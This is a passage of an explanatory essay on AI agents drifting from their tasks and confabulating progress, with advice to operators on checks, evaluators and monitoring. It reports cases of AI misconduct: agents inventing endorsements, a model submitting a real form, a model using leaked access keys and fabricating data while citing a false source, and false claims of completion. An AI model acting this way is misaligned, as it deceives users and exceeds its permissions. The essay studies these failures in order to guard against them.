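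Arike and colleagues link the drift to pattern-matching, a model's tendency to continue whatever pattern its context contains. Agents became more susceptible to it as the context grew. That would explain why a long detour is hard to leave, because by the time it ends, most of the context is about the detour. But the four models in the experiment are from 2024, and much better ones have since appeared.

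### Drift inherited from another agent's record

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the investment test with newer models, mostly from 2025. They changed the drift score so that it could return to zero if an agent corrected its course. Under 30 quarters of pressure, every newer model kept to the profit goal apart from minor fluctuations. Only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, drifted.

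The researchers then had newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Each model continued for ten quarters, with GPT-4o-mini's messages in its context and the same kind of pressure as before. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure when they started from scratch, now generally made the drift worse. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash typically recognised the right goal but struggled to act on it. In a variation, GPT-4o-mini completed a temporary goal and ten further quarters before the handover.

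| What the model started with | Tested models that consistently kept or returned to the right goal |
|---|---|
| A clean start and 30 quarters of pressure | All the newer models |
| GPT-4o-mini's record of drifting under pressure | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini |
| GPT-4o-mini's record with a temporary goal of 16 quarters | GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning |
| The same with a temporary goal of 32 quarters | GPT-5.1 |

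In the failures with the longest record, most of the models identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but they didn't sell the stocks that GPT-4o-mini had bought for the temporary goal. An agent with a bad plan could similarly get each new step right while keeping everything it had built on the old mistake. In the tennis club case, it might correct the meaning of status B and still print letters.

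Part of this came from unclear instructions. When Menon and colleagues explicitly told the agent to use its entire budget, including stocks it already held, GPT-5-mini went from struggling to succeeding consistently. Of the other models, some improved slightly, some hardly changed, and one got marginally worse.

In another experiment, each model built up its own record by pursuing profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers rewrote its original instructions to make low emissions the goal. No message announced the change, so the model had to notice that its instructions no longer matched its past work. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched. Menon and colleagues can't say whether the models that kept pursuing profit overlooked the change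 or chose to follow the record.

How well a model obeys direct instructions doesn't reliably predict what it will do with a misleading record. Menon and colleagues tested obedience by giving models one goal in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and the opposite goal in a user message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time, which fits their other results. But Qwen3-235B, the next most obedient, often drifted when given such a record, and some models that did badly on the obedience test resisted drift better than Qwen did.

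Reasoning seemed to make models immune to a bad record in the addition task used by Sinha and colleagues, but it only helped in several of these tests and didn't make models immune. Still, the pressure experiment used a single drifting run by GPT-4o-mini, with ten repetitions per model, and the newer models varied a lot between repetitions. In a smaller simulation of an emergency room, the effect of the record depended heavily on the setting.

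Both studies of goal drift gave agents competing goals and accurate information about the stocks, so the agents could drift without inventing any facts. The experiments therefore support the later part of the mechanism, in which an agent's past behaviour pulls it away from its task. They give some reason to restart a confused agent from a clean context, but they can't show how often an unchecked guess starts the drift.

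### A rejection that became an endorsement

A case from the AI Village did begin with a false inference. Claude Opus 4.1 had built a tool that helps people find out which benefits they can claim, and four Claude models set out to promote it to charities by email. Only Heifer International replied, sending separate rejections to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Opus 4.1 understood its rejection. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that because Heifer had answered, "this shows they read and reviewed our tool", though the charity had not said so. Sonnet then told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it, and called this "social proof".

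In later emails, Sonnet wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, and told another charity that Heifer had tested how fast it loaded, when o3 had actually done that test. Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed that Heifer had fully adopted the tool and that one or two other charities were about to use it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented praise from Heifer for the tool's potential in addiction recovery programmes. Opus 4.1's claims grew over tens of emails, until it wrote that Heifer had validated the tool and was "deploying globally".

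Opus had the information it needed to avoid this, because its memory file, which the harness included in every prompt, held both its own note of the rejection and Sonnet's claim of social proof. Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie in the agents' reasoning and suggests that they held two contradictory beliefs without noticing. Having a correct fact in the context evidently doesn't stop an agent from relying on a false one unless it compares the two.

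Passing the claim between agents probably made the error harder to catch. Sonnet 4.5 could have reread Heifer's email, but Haiku had only Sonnet's account of it. Each agent that repeated the claim also made it look better supported, although every version came from the same misreading.

The misreading may explain why the first batch of emails mentioned Heifer, but not why the agents invented support for their work. The same agents later promoted a daily puzzle game to journalists and podcast hosts, this time without a false claim from Sonnet to start them off. Most were accurate at first but were inventing things after five to ten emails. Opus wrote that many teachers were already using the game, Haiku wrote that major healthcare organisations had deployed it, and Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials. The models may have invented these endorsements because promotional emails usually contain them.

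Tekofsky chose vivid examples and didn't measure how fast the claims grew. The Claude models tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks. Most contained errors, but only a few dozen reached anybody because the models had also invented most of the addresses. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven accurate emails. GPT-5 also wrote seven but made up endorsements. Seven emails from each is too few for a useful comparison with the Claude models.

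### When a practice form fails to load

An agent that works around an obstacle can cause harm without making a long chain of errors. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) lists four kinds of unintended action that the company observed, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website.

In one of these cases, an unreleased research model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its report as persistence, meaning Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given. It says the cases of these four kinds it has found so far had minimal real-world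 impact.

The model was still filling in the form as asked, but the condition that made this harmless no longer held. A user who judged drift by how far the agent had strayed from the subject, or by how much extra work it had done, would have seen nothing wrong.

The published accounts don't establish whether the model guessed, and a reader would need the trajectory to find out. The model may have assumed, without checking, that the real website was another practice copy. Or it may have known the website was real and treated finishing the form as more important. The first error calls for checking whether a website is real, and the second for limiting what the agent may do on real ones.

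Another case in the report clearly involves a guess. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted several times because it wrongly expected one more confirmation page. That single guess caused all the damage. The harness could not undo the submission, so catching the error on the next step would have been too late.

Mediafax reports that an internal OpenAI model tried several workarounds to obtain revenue data before making it up. It tried access keys that other people had accidentally exposed in public code, and it tried to register with temporary email addresses. One key worked but gave access only to descriptions of the data. The model then invented the values and claimed that they came from the website the user had asked for. OpenAI discovered the incident ten days later and warns that such cases don't show how often its models behave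 like this. Someone reading a trajectory may therefore see many steps based on real tool results before the agent runs out of workarounds and guesses.

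## Setting up a task so that guesses meet a check

The agent could have saved the tennis club from 61 useless letters by checking the bank statement, but nothing in the secretary's request made it do so. Operators can arrange a task so that a wrong guess is caught by checking it against a test, a file or a person's knowledge before much work depends on it, even though they can't stop the agent from guessing. The choices below are in the order an operator has to make them. Most of the evidence for them comes from developers' accounts of what worked while they built agents, not from controlled experiments.

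### Say what counts as done

The secretary asked for a reminder to every member who hadn't paid, and left the agent to work out who those members were. It would have been better for the secretary to say that a member has paid if this year's bank statement shows their fee, and that the job is done when the agent has compared every name on its list with that statement. The agent didn't write the statement, so the comparison could have exposed a wrong guess about status B.

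Vague requests cause a lot of trouble in real work. In 44.10% of the episodes where an agent misread a developer's intention, Tang and colleagues trace the mistake to an important gap in the request. In one, the developer wanted separate pages to click through, and the agent built a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls. Episodes with this cause make up about 12% of all episodes in the study. The figure is rough, because a language model assigned the causes and matched the experts' answer only 72% of the time. Clearer requests would do little about the most common complaint, which is that the agent didn't follow a rule the developer had stated.

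Anthropic's *Best Practices for Claude Code* recommends giving the agent a way to verify its work above every other measure, though this ranking is Anthropic's judgement. Its example improves a request for a function that validates email addresses by listing one address that should pass and one that should fail, and telling the agent to run those tests. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* also recommends giving the reason for a request. If the secretary had added that she didn't want to embarrass anyone who had already paid, the agent would have known which mistake mattered most.

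A definition of done takes time to write, and it can be wrong. In *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk about their work at Anthropic, Prabaker and Wilson (2026) describe an early harness in which the first agent could list hundreds of features. If that list contained a bad design decision, every later session had to carry it out. In *Harness design for long-running application development*, Rajasekaran (2026) instead told his planning agent to describe what to deliver, not how to build it, which is sensible for people too. If an agent drafts the definition, a person should read it before the run starts. "Send a reminder to all 61 members with status B" is easy to test, but it includes the agent's guess about which members should get one.

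### Accept "blocked" as a result

An agent that can only return a finished product has to invent one when it gets stuck. The operator can't change what training rewarded, but can give the agent another way to finish. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, misreporting fell when the researchers stopped requiring a fixed answer format, which left room to mention the problem.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* includes a sample instruction for the agent to tell the user if a task is infeasible or a test is wrong, rather than work around the problem. Anthropic gives no figures for the instruction's effect. I'd write a more specific one.

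An operator can define three results, "done", "partly done" and "blocked", and specify what the agent must report with each. A blocked result should include the error message or missing item, what the agent tried, and what it would need to continue.

An agent that is allowed to stop may give up too early, so a blocked result needs evidence of the obstacle. Operators often try to prevent early stopping with forceful instructions, which can cancel the permission to stop. In one sample prompt, Anthropic tells agents that run low on context to be as persistent as possible and complete their tasks fully. OpenAI saw more harmful workarounds from GPT-5.6 Sol when instructions stressed persistence. A sample prompt for Claude Fable 5 is better because it tells the agent to end its turn only when the task is complete or it needs something only the user can provide.

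The harness also has to accept "blocked" as a result. Prabaker and Wilson describe a plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that sends the agent back to the task when it tries to stop. The agent can stop only by promising that the work is complete or by reaching a maximum number of rounds. If the task is impossible, the agent can stop early only by making a false promise, and Greenblatt saw Opus 4.5 make such promises under a similar rule. Letting the agent report that it is blocked would reduce that pressure, though nobody appears to have measured by how much.

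### Decide when the agent should ask

Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that when the user leaves something unspecified, Claude acts on its best guess of what they want. Telling the agent to ask whenever something is unclear works only if the agent notices that it is unclear.

*Ambig-SWE* (2025) tested that ability by removing information from coding problems in SWE-bench Verified. It examined whether agents detected the gap, asked a question aimed at it, and used the answer to improve their work. The models struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones. Newer models may do better, but an agent with this weakness will interrupt people who have already given enough information and stay silent when it should ask.

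Whether those interruptions save time depends on how often the agent misjudges a request and how long its wrong guesses take to fix. Suppose that 20 of 100 requests lack something important. The agent asks about 14 of them, and also about 24 of the 80 complete ones. The user has to answer 38 questions, most of them unnecessary, and six gaps still go unnoticed. At five minutes each, the questions take 190 minutes. If the agent would otherwise have guessed in those 14 cases and been wrong in half of them, and each wrong guess would have taken an hour to fix, asking saves 420 minutes of rework. If each would have taken only 20 minutes, asking saves 140 minutes of rework, which is less than the time spent answering questions, so it isn't worth it.

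For a single question, the agent should ask if

p × L > m

where p is the chance that its assumption is wrong, L is the time a wrong assumption would waste, and m is the time the question takes from the user. With a five-minute question and an hour of rework, the agent should ask whenever the chance of being wrong is above about 8%. With ten minutes of rework, the threshold is 50%. An overconfident agent will underestimate p, so an operator shouldn't leave the whole calculation to it. Rules based on the kind of gap are easier to follow:

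| What is missing | What the agent should do | At the tennis club |
|---|---|---|
| Something a tool can supply | Look it up | Open the bank statement to see who has paid |
| Something only the user knows, where a wrong guess is costly or hard to undo | Ask, and leave that part until the answer comes | Ask before posting letters to members without an email address |
| Something only the user knows, where a wrong guess is cheap to fix | Label an assumption and proceed | Assume a friendly tone for the draft reminder |

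The second row is close to Anthropic's advice for Claude Fable 5, which is to pause for destructive or irreversible actions, real changes of scope, and information that only the user has. If nobody is there to answer, the agent can finish whatever doesn't depend on the question and return "partly done".

A labelled assumption should include what would prove it false and which work depends on it. For example, an agent could write, "Assumption: B means unpaid. This is false if a B member's fee is on the bank statement. The list of 61 depends on this." The assumptions should be kept in a file, because the labels may be lost when the harness shortens the context. Prabaker and Wilson's harness regularly shows its agents the original specification again, and an operator could do the same with the open assumptions.

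A written rule is too weak for actions that nobody can undo. Tang and colleagues found agents that marked tasks as done without the approval the developer had required, even after repeated complaints. Anthropic acknowledges that its recommended instructions on payments don't enforce anything. For an agent that must never pay, it suggests tools that can only prepare a request, so that a person has to make the transfer. The same arrangement would have stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 from submitting its form while it waited for another confirmation page.

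Other researchers are trying to improve the questions themselves. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses rewards to teach models which questions to ask about software tasks, partly to reduce the burden on users. *SWE-Clar* (2026) addresses the harder case of a client who wants software built from scratch but has incomplete requirements.

### Split the work into units with their own checks

A check at the end of a long run may come too late. Suppose a job has N steps, which the operator splits into units of s steps. Each step has a 2% chance of an error, a check after each unit costs as much work as c steps, and the agent repeats the unit if the check fails. The expected amount of work is

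(N/s) × (s + c) / 0.98^s

For a 50-step job with checks that take five steps each, the expected work is 151 steps if the only check comes at the end. Splitting the job into five units of ten steps, with a check after each, lowers this to 92. But checking after every step raises it to 306, because the agent then spends most of its time checking. The formula assumes that checks catch every error and that errors are independent, so it is only a rough guide to the trade-off.

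Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a harness built around small units of work. Anthropic had asked Claude to build a copy of claude.ai, its chat website, over many sessions, each starting with an empty context. The agent tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in the project, an agent would see that some features existed and declare the whole job finished.

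In the new design, a first session lists more than 200 features, such as a user opening a new chat and getting a reply. Each entry includes the steps for testing the feature and starts out marked as failing. The first session also writes a script that starts the website, creates a file for progress notes, and makes an initial save in git, a tool that keeps earlier versions of the code.

In every later session, the agent begins by reading the notes and the git history. It then starts the website and tests the basic functions, which may reveal damage that went unreported in the previous session. Next, it picks one unfinished feature, builds it and tests it in a browser as a user would. If the feature works, the agent marks it as passing, saves the code and updates the notes. If a change goes badly, the agent can easily abandon it by using git to restore a working version.

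Marking every feature as failing at the start helps prevent false claims of completion, because an untested feature counts as unfinished. But the marks are only as reliable as the tests behind them. Before Anthropic told Claude to test in a browser, Claude often marked features as complete after narrower tests, without noticing that the features didn't work for a user. The agent also sets the marks itself. To discourage tampering, Anthropic used strongly worded instructions and stored the marks in JSON, a format the model was less likely to overwrite. A safer harness would let only the test program change a mark.

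Anthropic reports that browser testing improved performance dramatically, but gives no figures and no comparison with a simpler harness. Claude couldn't see the browser's built-in alert boxes during the tests, and features that used those boxes tended to have more bugs. Maxim Saplin, a developer who uses agents heavily, warns in *AI Agent Failure Modes Beyond Hallucination* that feature lists bring rigid plans, outdated marks and "checkbox theater".

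### Tie each progress entry to a result

Agents can also carry a guess forward in their notes between sessions, as the AI Village agents did with Heifer's supposed endorsement. Anthropic's remedy for Claude Fable 5 is an instruction to check each claim against a tool result from the current session before reporting progress, and to flag anything unverified. In Anthropic's tests, this "nearly eliminated" fabricated status reports, even on tasks designed to produce them. Anthropic doesn't publish the rates or describe the tasks, and it was testing its own model. But the instruction is easy to try, and operators can measure its effect on their own runs.

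In a stricter version, each entry in the record has a claim, the number of the tool call that supports it, and a status. The harness rejects an entry if no such tool call exists. At the tennis club, the agent would have had to support "identified the unpaid members" with a tool call showing who had paid, and its only evidence was the column of As and Bs.

This doesn't guarantee that the result supports the claim. When Gemini wrote that it had reverted its patch to astropy, it could have cited a real tool call that only showed the file was valid Python. The entry should name the test as well as the result, so a reader can judge whether the test could have failed. Anthropic's instructions for financial work add two useful conditions. The check must have come before the action that relied on it, and an agent that only heard about a check must name the person who did it.

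Prabaker and Wilson also have their agents record what they tried, which bug the evaluator found, and whether the fix worked. Failed attempts are worth keeping in the notes because the agent might otherwise repeat them in the next session. But in its sample instructions, Anthropic tells the agent to delete notes that turn out to be wrong.

### Give the checking to a separate evaluator

Rajasekaran found that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. He divided the job between a planner, which turns a short request into a specification, a generator, which writes the code, and an evaluator, which tests the result. Before building each unit, the generator proposes what it will build and how to test it, and the evaluator challenges the proposal until they agree. One agreement, for a game maker's level editor, had 27 criteria. The evaluator then tests the unit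 by clicking through the running program. If the unit falls below the threshold on any grade, it goes back to the generator with an explanation.

He compared this harness with a single agent on one request, which was to create a program for making retro video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5.

| | Time | Cost | Could he play the game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20 minutes | $9 | No, the characters appeared but didn't respond to the controls |
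| Planner, generator and evaluator | 6 hours | $200 | Yes, with rough physics and a wall he couldn't get past |

The single agent's program looked finished until somebody pressed a key, which is the kind of failure an evaluator is meant to catch. But this is one request with one run on each side, judged by the person who designed the harness. The harness also cost 22 times as much and took 18 times as long, so we can't tell how much the evaluator helped and how much the bigger budget did. A fairer test would give the single agent $200 as well, repeat both many times, and have people grade the programs without knowing which setup produced them.

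A separate evaluator can still be unreliable. Rajasekaran's early versions found real faults, then generated reasons to approve the work anyway. He had to repeatedly read their logs, find the judgements he disagreed with and rewrite the instructions. An evaluator can also share the generator's mistake. If both had accepted that B means unpaid, they could have agreed on excellent criteria for the letters without catching the error. The evaluator therefore needs evidence from outside the run. Advani's study likewise found a low rate of false success where a second party could verify the state.

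The design can even encourage drift. Rajasekaran told his planner to be ambitious, and it turned a one-sentence request into 16 features, including sound effects and an AI level designer. In his web design experiments, the generator's solutions also tended to become more complex as it responded to criticism. Such additions may be welcome in a demonstration, but not in a task like the tennis club's, which only called for an email. An operator who copies the design for ordinary work should tell the planner to add nothing to the request and have the evaluator fail any unit that goes beyond it.

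Whether the expense is worthwhile depends on the model. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic's harness no longer needed to split the work into units, and the evaluator checked the program only after the generator had built it. In a $124 run to build music software, the evaluator still found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. On tasks that the generator could handle alone, the evaluator was an unnecessary cost. Anthropic now advises removing verification instructions from prompts for Claude Opus 5, because that model already checks its work and the instructions make it check too much. Rajasekaran removed one component at a time to see which still mattered, which is a good habit whenever the model changes.

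### Rewriting a request to review 40 files

Suppose a developer's repository, the folder that holds her project's code, contains 40 files. She asks an agent to "review this repository and tell me if it has any security problems," but doesn't specify which problems matter or how much to read. If the agent reads 25 files and reports that it has reviewed the repository, she can't tell from the report that it skipped 15.

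She could write this instead:

> Review the 40 files in the attached list for places where the program uses a visitor's input without checking it first. For each problem, give the file, the line number and the line itself. Don't change any files. If you can't tell whether another file checks the input, open that file. If you still can't tell, list the question under "Unresolved". Don't state which files you have read, because the harness will add that to your report. If you can't finish, return "partly done" and give the reason.

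Anthropic's guide has a shorter instruction for the same purpose. It forbids the agent from making claims about code it hasn't investigated, unless it is certain of the answer. Anyone who borrows the instruction should delete the exception for certainty, because an agent that guesses confidently will apply it to its guesses.

The most important change is that the agent no longer writes the list of files. Before the run, a small program records the name and length of each file. During the run, the harness logs every tool result that contains text from one of them, with the line numbers. Afterwards the program combines these line numbers, counts each line once, and puts a table at the top of the report. In an invented run, the table might look like this:

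| Text that reached the agent | Files |
|---|---|
| Every line | 24 |
| Some lines | 9 |
| None | 7 |

If the agent also claims to have reviewed all 40 files, the seven unopened ones show that the claim is false, without a judge having to interpret its wording. The table reveals the gap just as well when a vague report never mentions it. It also shows the developer where to look next, unlike a warning that "some files may not have been fully reviewed."

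The program has to log what the agent received, not what it requested. In the astropy run, Gemini requested all of `html.py` but didn't receive the middle of it, so a log of requests would have wrongly counted the file as read. The same error would occur if the agent ran a script that opened all 40 files and printed only "OK", since none of their text would have reached the model. If the agent uses subagents, the log must include their tool calls too, because delegation in the OverclaimBench experiment raised coverage but not honesty about the remaining gaps.

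A table that listed only opened files would show 33 of 40 and leave out the fact that nine were only partly read. If one of the nine is `payments.py`, and the agent saw only the first 30 of its 600 lines, that table would still count the file as read. Reading part of a file is often reasonable, as long as the developer knows about it. With line counts, she can see how much was skipped and ask for the rest, or decide that a search for the relevant lines was enough.

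Even a complete line count can't show that the agent read carefully. If all 600 lines of `payments.py` arrive in one tool result, the table shows 100% whether the agent examined each line or skimmed the function names. Agents in OverclaimBench missed some defects even after seeing all the evidence. If the harness shortened the context before the agent wrote its report, the text may also no longer have been there.

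To test the agent's attention, the developer can plant a few known faults in a copy of the repository and see how many it reports. If it misses four out of five in files that the table shows as fully read, she shouldn't trust it when it reports no faults in other files. Finding all five is weaker evidence that the agent is attentive, because planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones. She also has to prepare the faults and remove them from the results, so the test makes more sense for a weekly review than for a one-time review.

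## Watching a run and deciding when to stop it

Even when a task has good checks, the operator has only the agent's messages to go by between them, and those mostly describe activity. The agent at the tennis club could truthfully report that it had sorted 61 letters by postcode, but the secretary couldn't tell from that whether the letters were going to the right people. The agent also writes its messages from the same context that holds its guesses, so a wrong guess tends to make the report wrong too.

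Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, compared an agent's claims of progress with measured results in a small pilot. In each cycle, the agent changed a piece of work, and simulated users that it couldn't access measured whether the change had helped. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the measured result stayed the same or got worse. Progress messages don't help an operator judge a run if the agent sends them whether or not the work has improved.

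### How well agents report the stage of a task

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* tested a simpler kind of report. It defines progress as the stage a task has reached, not as a percentage. The agent is gathering information, ready to act, partway through and has already changed something, or finished. A report is reliable if the agent makes it when one is due and names the stage the system is actually in.

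The first experiment used a benchmark in which agents help simulated customers with problems such as a slow phone connection. The researchers told the agents to end every message to the customer with a label for the current stage, and treated each message as a checkpoint. A program replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the system and determined the correct label without using the agent's label. The system looks the same in the first two stages, so either label counted as correct there.

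Of the eleven models that attempted all the phone tasks, four hardly ever included the label. The other seven almost always included one, but often the wrong one. The results for four generations of OpenAI models show how the weak point has moved:

| Model | Correct before acting | Correct partway through | Correct after finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
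| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

Most errors partway through understated the agent's progress. In the five models that did worst at that point, 82% to 90% of wrong labels named a stage the agent had already left, and the rest claimed completion too early. So the reports were unreliable, but they didn't mainly overstate progress, as we would expect if the agent were confabulating it. An understated report can still do harm if a customer believes that nothing in their account has changed yet.

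Astra's errors after finishing also understated its progress, and some of them look like sensible caution. In tasks that did not end in a transfer to a human, it never reported completion before the customer confirmed that the problem was solved. Astra also wrapped every label in extra formatting. The figures for Astra and Sol count labels inside such formatting, but a harness might reject them, and under that strict reading Astra scored zero at every stage.

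A correct stage label wouldn't expose a wrong guess, either. The tennis club agent could have correctly labelled its work as partway through while it designed payment slips for people who had already paid.

### When progress stays fixed and the report changes

The second experiment used 12 scripted scenarios, such as a user asking an assistant to move a meeting and then notify the participants. Each scenario had five checkpoints. The agent was supposed to report at four of them and act without reporting at the fifth. The script fixed everything before each checkpoint, so every model was given the same history.

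Six of the seven models in the main comparison were significantly less likely to report correctly during the task than at the end, with gaps of 29 to 89 percentage points. One model reported correctly at 97.4% of the final checkpoints and 8.2% of the earlier ones. Wrong labels were fairly rare this time. More often, the models left the label out or made the next tool call when they should have reported. For example, a model would notify a meeting's participants that it had moved before telling the user.

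Telling the model the true stage closed at most about a sixth of the gap. Even when asked for a plain sentence saying whether the task was complete or still in progress, models wrote the right one at only 43.7% of the checkpoints that called for it.

The researchers then changed the agent's situation but kept its progress the same, with the first of two steps finished. In one version, the agent still had the tool for the second step and was responsible for doing it. In the other, the tool was gone and a note said that another system would handle the step. False claims of completion rose from 6.2% of responses in the first version to 64.4% in the second, with increases in all nine models tested. Some models may have meant that they had nothing left to do, which would be a reasonable reading of the note. In a follow-up that varied the two changes separately, however, each contributed to the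 increase. An operator should therefore be especially suspicious of a completion report from an agent that has just lost a tool.

Asking a model again about its progress may not correct a false report of completion. After six models had wrongly reported completion, the researchers asked them directly about the stage, and all 820 answers repeated the error. Greenblatt got better results when he asked agents whether they had followed all their instructions, so the wording or the situation may matter. When a model had only left out the stage label, it named the right stage 98% of the time when asked directly, although the right answer in all of those cases was that it still needed information.

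These errors matter more when the harness acts on them. The researchers surveyed 17 agent frameworks, and in 13 of them, whether the run continues normally depends on a signal from the model. They also compared several stopping rules on scripted tasks, in 576 runs per rule. When the harness read the stage labels and ended any run with a missing label, agents completed 40.8% of the tasks. When it ignored labels and handed the turn to the user whenever the agent replied without a tool call, they completed 53.8%. Under the first rule, missing labels ended 22.7% of the runs, and false claims of completion ended only 1.6%. Agents under that rule also had extra instructions about labels, which may explain part of the difference.

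Agents had the highest completion rate, 81.1%, when the harness tracked the state of the task, told them to continue if work remained, and let them use default values for missing details. Without permission to use defaults, they completed 40.8%, so giving the harness control doesn't help much if the agent is still waiting for an answer.

### Warning signs and their innocent explanations

The tool calls and their results are better evidence than the commentary. Five signs are worth looking for, but each can have an innocent explanation:

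| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| The agent relies on a name, file or rule that it never read | It is general knowledge, such as a standard Python function | Search the tool results for it, then open the source |
| An error keeps returning and the agent's diagnosis stays the same | The fault is outside the agent's work, such as an unreliable network | Look for a test that could have proved the diagnosis wrong |
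| The changes are far larger than the task implies | Most of the lines are backups or files that a program generated | See which files changed and what the task needed from them |
| A new subtask has no link to the request | It is a hidden requirement, such as installing a missing library | Ask which part of the request would fail without it |
| The agent pivots without a new observation | It noticed something in an earlier result | Find that result in the trajectory |

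No study has tested these five signs together, but there is some evidence on most of them. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) gives a clear example of the first. An agent that wrote code to operate a company's business software decided that damaged LED boards had to go in the fridge, although nothing in the system supported this. The code still ran, because the software raised an error for a misspelled field name but could not detect an invented storage rule.

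Repetition alone is a weak sign of trouble. In *SWE-Trail* (2026), 44% to 48% of the files that coding agents read were ones they had already read in the same run. That figure includes reads after an edit, when looking again makes sense. Even when repetition is a sign of trouble, the cause may not be a wrong guess. *Can Coding Agents Solve Repository-Level Issues with Rendered Code?* (2026) describes an agent that found the right files, then spent 121 steps hesitating and rereading them without producing a fix. A repeated error is a stronger sign if the agent also repeats its explanation, as Gemini did when it blamed its editing command for one indentation error after another.

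The length of a run is easy to measure but hard to interpret. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed coding runs were longer than successful ones on average, by 12.6% to 82.5% depending on the agent and the benchmark. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) points out that a link between short runs and success may come from the harness, which might search more efficiently or cut runs off early. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that the link reversed between two sets of customer service tasks, with failed runs having longer transcripts than successful ones for an airline but slightly shorter ones for a shop. An operator should compare a run only with earlier runs of the same kind of task in the same harness.

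The last sign worth checking is a long passage of reasoning that ends in a new plan, with no tool call in between. The evidence for it is a press account, *‘We may be flying blind’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which reports that researchers at Amazon found that agents left to reason for too long without checking their environment form false assumptions about it and then issue commands based on them.

### Automatic alarms and stated confidence

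A person can't watch every step, so researchers have built programs that raise an alarm during a run. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, trained monitors on healthy runs to notice when a new run departs from the usual pattern of text, tool calls and errors. Dubey planted most of the failures, and most of the agents used small models. Across several collections of runs, the main monitor caught 48% to 100% of loops. It also caught 66% to 86% of sudden changes of goal in four of the five collections that contained any.

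It did much worse on the failures closest to confabulated progress. Every monitor that flagged surprising steps missed slow drift, because each step was a predictable continuation of the last. The monitors caught one of three fabrications that arose without a planted fault. A monitor trained on one model did no better than chance on another until Dubey retrained it. Operators can use such alarms to stop an agent that is going in circles, but an agent that triggers no alarm may still be off course.

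*PrefixGuard* (2026) and *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) try to predict failure from the early part of a run by learning from past runs that succeeded or failed. An operator starting a new kind of task may not have such records.

Asking the model how likely the run is to succeed would be simpler. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, using three models on 100 difficult coding tasks. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through each run, they showed the work so far to another agent based on the same model and asked for the probability of success. The models gave a successful run a higher estimate than a failed one between 49% and 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

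The estimates became less optimistic over the run. Claude Opus 4.5's average fell from 58% to 17%, when the true success rate was 27%. But its confidence fell slightly more in the runs that succeeded than in those that failed. An operator who stopped every run in which Claude became doubtful would have stopped some that were going to succeed.

### How often to check

Suppose drift starts with probability e on each step, a check costs as much as s steps of work, and the operator checks every k steps. The checks themselves cost s/k per step. Drift starts in a fraction of about ek of the intervals between checks. On average it starts halfway through, so it wastes k/2 steps before the next check, which comes to ek/2 per step of the run. The total overhead per step is therefore about

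s/k + ek/2

Checking more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

k = √(2s/e)

If a check costs two steps and drift starts on 1% of steps, the best interval is √(4/0.01) = 20 steps, and the overhead is 0.1 + 0.1, or 20%. The interval doesn't have to be exact:

| Steps between checks | Cost of checking | Cost of drift | Total overhead |
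|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 2.5% | 42.5% |
| 10 | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| 20 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 40 | 5% | 20% | 25% |
| 80 | 2.5% | 40% | 42.5% |

An operator can estimate e from old trajectories. If drift started at 10 of the 1,000 steps that began on course, e is about 0.01.

The most doubtful assumption is that a check always finds the drift. If each check finds it only half the time, drift continues for one extra interval on average. Checking every 20 steps then has an overhead of 40%, and the best interval falls to about 12 steps, where the overhead is 35%. These figures also assume that each check has an independent chance of finding the drift. Counting the letters against the Bs, for example, would miss the tennis club error every time.

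As with a separate evaluator, the evidence has to come from outside the run. Park and Choi also tried a language model as a judge, giving it the full work, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts. Of the changes it accepted, 44% had made the real results worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. These errors disappeared on a second task, where success was visible in the work itself. A model can count a document's sections by reading it, but the tennis club's letters don't show who has paid. A two-step check of that run might compare the latest work with the secretary's original request, then look up two or three of the supposedly unpaid members on the bank statement.

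The formula also assumes that the operator can keep the good work from before the drift began. If the only safe choice is to go back to the previous check, the operator loses the whole interval, and the expected loss from drift doubles to ek per step. The best interval is then √(s/e), or about 14 steps in this example, with an overhead of 28%. Restarting the agent and handling false alarms would add to the overhead.

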